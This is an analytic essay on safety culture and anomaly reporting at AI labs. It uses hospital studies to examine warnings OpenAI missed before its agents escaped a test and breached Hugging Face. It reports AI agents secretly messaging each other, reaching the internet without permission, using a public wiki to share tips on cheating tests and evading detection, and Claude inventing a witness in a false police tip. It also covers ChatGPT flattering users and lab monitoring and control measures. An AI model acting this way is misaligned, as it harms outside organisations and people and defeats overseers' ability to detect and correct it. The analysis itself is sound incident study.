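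Tucker and Singer randomly selected 92 American hospitals and randomly assigned 24 of them to an 18-month programme. Senior managers spent between 30 minutes and two hours watching work in an area such as the emergency department. They also held informal meetings where staff could raise safety concerns, then met to decide what to do about them. On average, the hospitals identified 19 problems per area and acted on 11.

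Nurses rated how far they agreed that quality and safety were improving where they worked, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in 56 areas with the programme and stayed at 3.8 in 138 similar areas without it. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Tucker and Singer estimated the programme's effect at −0.17, which is small but in the opposite direction to their prediction.

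They think the visits raised hopes that managers then disappointed. In one emergency department, the manager spent a whole meeting getting staff to rank their problems and left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of the problems, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. In a ward at another hospital, nurses complained that the medication room was too small for two people. Managers moved it to a larger room, and the rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. The chief operating officer called the problem "a little thing" but said he had seen how difficult it was for the nurses when he watched them work.

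Across the programme, ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy and where senior managers took responsibility for a larger share of problems. The paper overstates both results. It reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of easy problems (27 percentage points) corresponds to a one-point rise in the rating, but its regression implies a one-point rise only if the share goes from 0% to 100%. An increase of 27 percentage points would therefore add about 0.27 points. The equivalent figure for senior managers' responsibility is about 0.18, not the 0.79 in the paper. Hospitals also chose which problems to solve, so other differences between them may explain these results.

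Ratings may also have been lower because nurses whose chief executive had just asked them to list hazards noticed more of them, and so thought safety was getting worse when only their attention had changed. The safety officer at one hospital thought the programme had "heightened the awareness" of problems, and that this caused resentment when nobody resolved them. Incident data might have helped show whether safety had actually got worse, but the hospitals refused to share it.

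Tucker and Singer suspect that ignored suggestions make people less willing to offer more, though they did not measure whether nurses reported less afterwards. If they are right, an AI company that saves effort by investigating only the anomalies with high severity scores would probably discourage reporting, because most of the people who log something will see nothing happen. The company could reduce this effect by also fixing some trivial anomalies that take only an hour or two, and by telling the other people who logged anomalies why it has left theirs alone.

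Judging by the hospital evidence, the quick response to the safety researcher's first hunch about goblins probably encouraged any other OpenAI staff who heard about it to raise vague suspicions.

### Programmes that increased the number of reports

Clegg, West and Anderson (2018) counted reports directly at outpatient clinics run by Novant Health, a hospital group in North Carolina. In a 15-month programme, clinics taught staff that they could report safety events anonymously and voluntarily, and gave them monthly feedback. Reports rose significantly during the programme. The researchers compared six clinics that took part with 18 of similar size and specialty, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation. But the programme changed what staff knew about reporting and the feedback they got, not how leaders talked about errors.

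The University of Illinois Hospital has a longer record, dating from 2006, when it adopted a programme called the Seven Pillars for responding to patient harm. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *More hospitals begin to apply lessons from seven pillars process*, the hospital encourages staff to report incidents, investigates them, tells the patient what happened, and apologises. It may also waive its fees.

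*The "Seven Pillars" response to patient safety incidents* (Lambert, Centomani, Smith and colleagues, 2016) analysed the hospital's records from 2002 to 2014. After the programme began, incident reports nearly doubled and the number of malpractice claims halved. These changes lasted more than seven years, too long to be explained by initial enthusiasm alone. They suggest that a hospital can be candid with patients about its errors without discouraging staff from reporting them.

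It is uncertain how much of the change came from candour. Incident reporting is one of the seven pillars, so the hospital was also asking staff directly for more reports. Lambert and colleagues allowed for trends that had begun before the programme, but they had no comparison hospital. Reports also grew over those years at Virginia Mason, which had a different system. The fall in claims makes it less likely that reports doubled because more patients were harmed, but apologies and waived fees could reduce claims even if harm stayed the same.

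A larger study of a similar programme had less encouraging results. *Comparison of Health Care Worker Satisfaction Before vs After Implementation* covers 56 hospitals, 19 of which handled their first case under the programme during the study. Staff rated how difficult it was to discuss errors where they worked. After the first case, the average rating changed by −0.027 (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.040), so an improvement of more than about a tenth of a point is unlikely. Staff were also no more likely to think their workplace handled errors appropriately or made it easy to learn from them.

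The two results are compatible. Staff may report more because the hospital has asked them to and acts on the reports, even if they find errors as awkward to discuss as before. Most people at the 19 hospitals may also never have heard about the first case, since it concerned one patient. Neither study isolates the effect of leaders' words, because in both a leader's apology came with an investigation and a change in how the hospital treated the patient.

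### From a supervisor's conversation to a public post

These studies are about supervisors and managers who spoke to their own staff, usually about their current work. A chief executive who jokes about goblins on X is speaking to millions of people about a defect that most of the company's employees did not work on. The effect of such a joke probably depends on team leads, given what Zohar and Luria (2005) found about work groups. Zohar and Polachek expected changes in how senior managers talk to spread to the shop floor, but they did not test this. In the only experiment here that involved chief executives, their presence did not help.

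Frequency is another difference. An engineer who speaks to her team lead once every working day has about 60 conversations with him in 12 weeks. If those conversations changed as much as the ones in Zohar's 2002 experiment, the number that touched on safety would rise from about five to 35. A few memes over the same period are a much smaller change, and they don't give her a chance to ask whether an anomaly she has found is worth logging.

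The hazards also differ. A factory worker usually knows that he should wear earplugs, and his supervisor only has to convince him that it matters. An engineer who sees a model thank the compiler doesn't know whether there is anything to report. Daily reminders about safety might make her follow testing rules more carefully without prompting her to mention what the model did. The study of Belgian nurses is a better guide because it shows that a team can take safety seriously without being open about mistakes.

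The finding that follow-through matters is more likely to carry over, because an engineer, like a nurse, can easily see whether anyone acts on her report. If she logs the compiler anomaly and someone tells her the next day what they found, she learns that her company follows up on reports, and a public statement could not easily convince her otherwise. Altman's Slack reply to an employee's report would therefore be closer to what these researchers studied than anything he posts on X.

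An AI company could also copy Zohar and Polachek's method without taking much of its managers' time. Each of the 13 supervisors attended two 45-minute sessions, which came to less than 20 hours in total. The company could ask engineers what had seemed important to their team lead in their last conversation, including whether the lead wanted to hear about odd model behaviour. It could then show half of the leads the answers and use AI judges to estimate the reporting rate in every team. This would test the effect of private talk inside an AI company, but not the effect of a public joke.

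## Early warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times in the previous six weeks. The first came about four weeks after Altman's "extra goblins" meme, but no evidence connects the two. Most of what went wrong happened after someone had noticed the anomaly.

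### Three warnings in six weeks

The fullest account of the early warnings is in a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In May, AI agents in training began leaving each other notes on an internal OpenAI service for fetching software. In one of the first notes, an agent asked whether any other agent had a file it couldn't find and could upload it. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

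A note asking for a lost file probably looked harmless. The internet access was a clearer warning because it broke an explicit restriction. Staff noticed both, so the failure was in reporting them or in passing the reports on. OpenAI has not said whether the team logged what it saw or, if it did, who received the log.

The second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the internal service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted this decision, but OpenAI left the alert out of the blog post summarising its report.

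The monitoring worked on 27 June, and the responders investigated and found the message board, so the failure was one of judgement. It is hard to say more because OpenAI has not published what the on-call staff were thinking. The critical essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI's report contains hardly any reasoning by employees.

One plausible explanation is that the activity looked like a normal part of the test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, so a responder might expect to see hacking. If so, the mistake was similar to the one NASA's managers made when they called foam loss "in-family". In both cases, people recognised the type of event and paid less attention to the fact that it was happening where it shouldn't.

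Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the internal service. The next day, responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. The tests resumed on 7 July. Rebuilding the service erased the message board, but those leading the response did not know that the board existed or why messages between agents mattered, and by 8 July the agents had built another one.

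This was mainly a failure to pass on information. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the message board, the responders only eight days earlier, but the leaders did not know about it. They treated the problem as an ordinary security fault, for which closing the hole and restarting is a reasonable response. If they had known about the board, they might have asked why the agents kept looking for holes.

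| | Did staff notice? | Did they report it? | Did it reach the leaders handling the 5 July incident? | Did staff judge it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| **27 June** | Yes, through a monitoring tool | Yes, to on-call staff | Apparently not | No |
| **5 July** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without the earlier sightings | Only as a security fault |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the activity of its own agents, which it connected to the breach on 20 July.

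### Why scattered warnings look weak

Each warning may have seemed tolerable to the people who saw it because they saw only that one. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a test has a serious containment problem. Such a problem would make notes between agents four times as likely, and a network alert and an outage each five times as likely.

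The notes alone raise the manager's estimate from 5% to 17%, and either the alert or the outage alone raises it to 21%. Someone who knows about all three multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 19 by 4, 5 and 5, which gives 100 to 19, or 84%. If the company stops a test when the estimate passes 50%, no single warning is enough, but the notes and the alert together are barely enough (51%).

This calculation assumes that the warnings are independent. At OpenAI the same agents were behind all of them, so the combined figure should be lower than 84%. The basic problem remains. Vaughan, writing about NASA, called it structural secrecy.

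Hindsight can also make these warnings seem more significant than they were. People know about them because a breach followed, but OpenAI's responders had presumably seen other alerts that came to nothing. That is a better excuse for the decision of 27 June than for the missing information on 5 July, because telling colleagues about an improvised message board would have taken very little effort.

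### The e-mails about monitoring

Months before the breach, two employees e-mailed top executives with a broader concern that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to messages seen by The New York Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

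These employees noticed a problem and reported it in writing to people with the power to fix it. The executives then judged badly, citing the schedule. The engineer in the running example stayed silent in the week before a launch because her own work was late. Here staff spoke up despite the deadline, and schedule pressure affected the executives' decision instead.

OpenAI's later findings suggest that the two were right about monitoring. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that its monitors for models' written reasoning did not run on the tests involved in the breach. It estimates that its current system would have called in the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

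The AI critic Gary Marcus reacted by calling for OpenAI's management to be replaced. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) describes the company as greedy, a stronger claim than two e-mails and a reply can support. But the reply is better evidence of the company's real priorities than any public joke, because the executives chose speed when it conflicted with safety.

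The article also weakens the connection with Altman. According to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make most everyday security decisions and that Altman is not deeply involved. So Altman, who joked about goblins, probably didn't usually handle warnings like these. The employees also sent their e-mails months before the July breach, possibly before Altman posted his meme on 28 April.

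OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns. Those channels existed, and the employees got an answer. Pusateri also conceded that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster.

### The German wiki

From May, OpenAI's agents had also been using DseWiki, a little-used public German site for programmers, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits and shared tips on cheating in tests and avoiding detection. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents.

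On 4 September, Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people told the reporters that OpenAI officials had learned of the hijacking weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

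OpenAI's spokesperson responded, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The spokesperson also said that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that breach. Willison called the denial "quite narrow". It covers the legal team but not the other people who allegedly resisted, and it refers to "the incident", while the sources described an attempt to look beyond a single incident. But the allegation rests on anonymous sources, and an outsider can't tell whether the lawyers opposed an investigation or only asked to limit it.

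Later coverage made the allegation sound stronger. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet. The Reuters article makes the serious but different allegation that officials kept the episode secret and colleagues resisted a wider inquiry.

If the Reuters account is right, some staff knew about the wiki and some wanted to investigate further, so the failure again came after people had noticed the problem. The researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, which suggests that someone at the company acted on the problem. But OpenAI did not tell the public. Nolan reports that two members of Congress wrote to the company after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer.

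Legal caution would explain this better than humour does. A company facing questions from lawmakers has reasons to keep an inquiry narrow, regardless of how its chief executive talks about goblins. The Post Office had a similar motive to avoid written records of Horizon's bugs.

The outside investigation could not determine why staff had let the earlier warnings pass. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety groups, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. The sighting in May, the alert on 27 June and the response on 5 July all came earlier. The groups received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the models' reasoning, so the public now knows far more about why the agents acted as they did than about the on-call staff's reasons.

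David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for their access. The worry is fair, but METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis with details that OpenAI's own report lacked. The narrow period they had to work with limited what they could learn about safety culture more than any reluctance to criticize OpenAI did.

### What employees said about the culture

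David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he objected to OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. The company finds problems and then improves its safeguards, which he thinks "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models become more capable.

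Robinson's criticism is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's leaders made jokes. Trial and error was good enough for the goblins, which hurt nobody, but it is much more dangerous when the first clear sign of a problem is a break-in at another company.

Three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs around the start of October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the breach investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three warn that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They write that staff could previously raise safety concerns and disagree openly.

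OpenAI rejects the three fired employees' account. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and has not abandoned its safety commitments. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* also covers the company's reply to the claim that safety staff will now be afraid. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company also made its case to staff in an internal memo.

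The letter is useful evidence whoever is right about the dismissals, because the three researchers had strong reasons to criticise OpenAI yet described its culture before October as unusually open. If Altman's jokes in April and May had made people reluctant to raise concerns, these researchers were well placed to notice. But they worked on safety full-time, and an engineer on a product team may have found it harder to speak up. They also had a motive to overstate how good the earlier culture was, since that would make the current one look worse.

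Their account is compatible with the e-mails. Psychological safety makes it easier for staff to raise concerns with executives, who may still ignore them because they have other priorities.

Wang's case could have a particularly strong effect on reporting. According to the letter, she had been given access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. On her account, this was a human error, and Marx would respond by consoling her and fixing the access. OpenAI may have had other information about her conduct, but colleagues who know only her version could conclude that it is safer to close the message and keep quiet.

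The dismissals probably added more to staff's fear than a relaxed tone from leaders could have removed. The researchers complained as much about unclear rules as about harshness, writing that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". People who can't tell what they might be punished for may also avoid harmless actions, such as sharing an odd result with an outside expert.

Fear had not stopped everyone from speaking out. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In early October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described leading researchers as rebelling at their own companies. In November, Axios reported that some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that new internal models were too powerful to use safely, according to a summary in The New Voice of Ukraine, *OpenAI and Anthropic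 researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. These researchers accused managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety.

These protests show that many employees were willing to disagree with their leaders about large risks. They are weaker evidence that employees would report small anomalies, because someone reporting an anomaly doesn't have the support that comes with signing a public petition alongside 393 colleagues. An employee who logs a strange note between two agents does so alone and may have to admit that she doesn't know what the note means.

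### From a useful capability to a warning shot

OpenAI's public tone became more serious in stages. On 20 July, the company published the calm report on long-running models that Mowshowitz criticised for its "missing mood". The next day, it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI used the occasion to argue that models with strong hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. The argument is reasonable, but in making it OpenAI presented a failure partly as a demonstration of a useful skill.

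Within days, OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented" and "an important moment for AI safety", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company promised a technical report, but Brockman avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way.

By 26 August, OpenAI was calling the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and something that "should never have occurred". It accepted more blame in its blog post than in the technical report it released the same day. In the report, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while in the post it wrote that some of them "should have".

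Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further on 6 September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He calls for "extreme caution" and argues that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he also thinks the need to defend against dangerous AI is the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly.

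This framing is grave, and OpenAI backed it with expensive delays to its frontier research. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Employees could see the delays in their own schedules.

However, OpenAI did not immediately disclose more when its language became graver. If the Reuters sources are right that officials had known about the wiki for weeks by 4 September, some of those officials probably knew about it when OpenAI published its "warning shot" post. The company confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it.

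### How well each view explains the missed warnings

The timing and one decision fit the view that light talk about defects does harm. A few weeks after the chief executive joked about a defect, on-call staff saw something odd and decided that it could continue. A colleague underrating an anomaly that someone has reported is the kind of error that would be expected if the view were right. But nothing suggests that the on-call staff had the goblins in mind, and they were dealing with unauthorised movement through a network, which is very different from a funny word.

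Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the breach, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Altman's jokes cannot explain failures at companies he doesn't run, so they may not be needed to explain OpenAI's failure either. This comparison is rough, and the jokes could still have made things slightly worse at OpenAI.

The letter and the e-mails show that staff did raise concerns, which gives some support to the view that a relaxed culture keeps people reporting problems. But as with Challenger, reports were not enough. Even if staff reported every problem, a company could still miss a breach if one team's report never reached the next team, or if the person who read it didn't want to delay a launch.

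Incentives and rules best explain how OpenAI handled the early warnings. Executives cited the release date when they turned down a request for better monitoring. No single person seems to have been responsible for connecting what staff saw in May, June and July. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and that it had to clarify who decides whether to stop a test.

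OpenAI's new rules address the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The company is setting severity levels at which staff must escalate a problem, whether an employee or an automated monitor detects it. The rules also reverse the burden of proof for the most severe automated alerts, since responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

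This explanation also has a weakness. OpenAI already had an incident response plan and a policy for raising concerns, and the on-call staff in June apparently had the chance to recommend stopping the test. Tone could have influenced their judgement, but so could tiredness, the schedule or earlier false alarms.

OpenAI's behaviour after the breach can't settle whether leaders' public talk affects internal reporting, because too much changed at once. The company adopted a graver tone, tightened its escalation rules, extended its monitoring, slowed its research and, on 16 September, introduced its framework for reporting misalignment. Employees also learned from the breach that an agent's strange behaviour can end in a break-in at another company. If staff logged twice as many anomalies a week in late September as in June, any of these changes could explain the increase. The rise in reports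 at Boeing after the door plug blew out is hard to interpret for the same reason.

OpenAI could learn a little from the gaps between these events. The reporting framework came three weeks after the "warning shot" post, and the dismissals came about two weeks after the framework. Weekly counts of each team's reports might show whether reporting rose before the framework or fell after the dismissals. But two other changes would lower the counts even if staff were just as willing to report. Some research workloads were paused, so there were fewer odd outputs to see, and less misbehaviour is visible in the written reasoning of Astra, the model OpenAI unveiled in early September.

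## Public framing at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in three other episodes

Too much changed at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to isolate the effect of its leaders' tone. Comparing companies could help if their leaders spoke differently about similar defects. Three other episodes come fairly close to meeting that condition: ChatGPT flattered its users, Grok made sexualised pictures of real people, and Claude sent the police a false tip about a murder. The leaders spoke differently, but so much else differed that the comparison supports only modest conclusions.

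### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model praised users and agreed with them too readily. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI admitted could endanger mental health. The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. According to the post, this pattern existed before the update, but the update made it much worse.

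This was a far more serious defect than the goblins, yet Altman first spoke of it lightly. He wrote on X that the model "glazes too much", slang for lavishing praise. The remark made the defect sound like an irritating habit, though he had also admitted it promptly. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

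OpenAI soon became more apologetic, writing "We fell short" in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The statement was graver than Altman's remark but explained little, and Willison called it "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published the detailed account of the faulty reward signals, which Altman introduced by saying "we missed the mark". Willison was delighted with it and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Within about a week, OpenAI had published two serious statements, of which only the second was informative, so a grave tone is a poor guide to how much a company will disclose.

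The post-mortem also shows that staff came close to identifying the problem. They had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not used in launch decisions. The expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI later described its decision to launch anyway as "the wrong call".

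Altman made his remark after the launch, so it cannot have discouraged the testers, who had spoken up anyway. OpenAI made an error of judgement, though an easier one to make than it looks in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten has a serious defect, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they will be uneasy about 8 bad ones and 18 good ones. Their unease raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 31%, which is a strong reason to investigate further. But a company that held back every update that made testers uneasy would delay more than two good ones for each bad one.

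OpenAI promised to accept some of those delays. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

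The goblin episode is weak evidence of whether OpenAI kept the central promise, because releasing GPT-5.5 with a harmless habit was reasonable. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do if testers felt uneasy about something that might be dangerous and the schedule was tight.

### Grok's sexualised images in January 2026

In January 2026, people around the world objected to the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in pictures. TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* reports that users made more than a million sexualised images with Grok, including deepfakes of real women and minors.

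Two former xAI employees told The Verge that the company's priorities were to blame. One called safety "a dead org at xAI". The other said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* adds that, according to one of them, many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content. Both sources were anonymous, and at least one had left before the wave of departures that prompted the coverage. Their accounts agree, but two unhappy former employees can't establish what most staff thought.

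Musk publicly explained the departures in terms of efficiency. He wrote on X that xAI had been reorganised to "improve speed of execution", and that "unfortunately we had to part with some people". Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that he told employees on 11 February, at a meeting he made public, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." A month later he wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported this alongside the departure of Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation.

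Those statements neither refute nor confirm the former employees' complaint. A chief executive can want speed without objecting to safeguards. Still, Musk's remark about velocity was a clearer signal to staff than a joke would have been, because he addressed it to them directly and left little doubt about which goal he was praising.

The best-known departure of someone responsible for safety was that of co-founder Jimmy Ba, who led both research and safety. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he announced it in a post thanking Musk. xAI had lost another co-founder and at least six other researchers in the preceding weeks, so there is no good reason to read Ba's departure as a protest about Grok's images.

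In a lawsuit, former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was failing to prioritise Grok's safety. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject. If this is true, colleagues who knew about it had a strong reason to keep their own concerns to themselves. This pressure against speaking up would also have existed months before the uproar over the images, so nothing Musk said about the images could have created it.

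### Whether Grok had a defect

A training defect is unintended, and it isn't clear that Grok's behaviour was unintended. Grok was following users' instructions when it undressed people in photographs. This was a defect if xAI had trained Grok to refuse such requests and the refusals failed. But if xAI had decided to allow sexual images and had no reliable way to check who was in them, the images were a foreseeable result of a product decision.

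The former employees' account suggests that much of the material fell into the second category. But it is hard to believe that xAI wanted Grok to make the images of minors, which probably resulted from a missing or faulty safeguard. An inquiry could distinguish between these possibilities by comparing the images with the written rules xAI gave its trainers at the time. Legality is a separate matter, since a company can permit something that the law forbids.

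The distinction between a defect and a permitted use affects how hard it is to speak up. An engineer who reports a defect is telling her boss that the model does something he doesn't want, whereas objecting to a permitted use means telling him that he wants the wrong thing. Hospital staff found it harder to raise a colleague's behaviour than a system fault, and objecting to the owner's policy is presumably harder still.

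If the former employees are right, Musk had told xAI staff what he wanted, so they didn't need to guess from his tone whether he cared about restrictions. The episode is therefore better evidence about leaders' priorities than about the way they talk.

### Claude's false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model visited random web pages, thought of a task for each and carried it out. One was a police page with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude wrote of "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The police page contained no description of a suspect.

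Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It later pointed out that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The people who wrote the test therefore share the blame, but the model still should not have invented a witness in a murder case to complete an example task. Anthropic evidently thought the model was partly at fault too, since it said it was changing its training to make such misbehaviour less likely.

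The tip did no known harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police told the Associated Press the tip had never reached them and that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

No one at Anthropic knew about the tip for the first 72 days after Claude sent it, which was 89% of that 81-day delay. The company found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's call to the police to 7 October. Anthropic published its report two days after that call, within the 12 business days that OpenAI's disclosure framework allows for a case needing a minor investigation.

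### Why it took Anthropic 72 days

The order in which Anthropic searched best explains the slow detection. It began reviewing old transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company started with cybersecurity tests, in which the models were not supposed to have internet access. It later added tests that deliberately gave Claude access, such as the one that produced the tip. Even then, it looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins it had already found before turning to less severe ones.

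Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search sensibly looked for the worst cases first, and it found three in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic noticed the gap only in August, while it was gathering material to share with METR.

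Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The review found the four known cases again and nothing else as serious.

The scale excuses only part of the delay. Anthropic had sent a model to random websites and let it fill in forms. A list of the forms it submitted would have been much shorter than 9.2 million transcripts, and someone could have read it the next morning. Anyone who saw a police tip form on that list would probably have looked further.

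No employee is known to have seen the tip before 28 September, so a leader's tone could not have affected whether anyone spoke up about it. A grave tone could still have helped indirectly, by leading the company to spend more on monitoring. But a rival's breach, which became public three days after Claude sent the tip, set off the search.

### How grave Anthropic's tone was

Anthropic's language about the tip was sober but not especially grave. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic stresses that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Besides the tip, the cases included running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting around a fee to reach data. The company used stronger words about its earlier problems at the end of August, when it admitted to "a failure of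 operational security" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Philadelphia police were graver than Anthropic, and reminded technology firms that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

Both descriptions are accurate. The impact was minimal because a spam filter happened to catch the message, not because of anything Anthropic had done. The tip was a near miss, because a detective who read it might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

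Anthropic's actions were more severe than its wording. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had paused some training and some cybersecurity tests after the earlier incidents. The company also built a monitor that stops a model in real time if it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. That monitor would probably have missed the police tip, since the test was meant to have internet access. In October, Anthropic said its newer tools blocked every case it had described. It also switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that the monitoring was reliable. Staff who have to redesign their tests will notice that restriction more than the wording of a report.

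### What else differed between the companies

The table sets the episodes side by side. The entries for xAI are the least certain, because they rest mostly on former employees.

| | ChatGPT's flattery | Grok's images | Claude's false tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of problem** | Training defect | Permitted use, failed safeguards or both | Model misbehaviour and incomplete instructions |
| **How leaders spoke** | Lightly, then apologetically | In favour of speed; allegedly against restrictions | Soberly, stressing the small impact |
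| **What staff noticed or said** | Testers felt uneasy before launch | An engineer says he complained in 2025 | Nothing known until a search of the logs |
| **What changed inside** | Promise to let behaviour block launches | Reorganisation for speed | Internet access switched off in tests |

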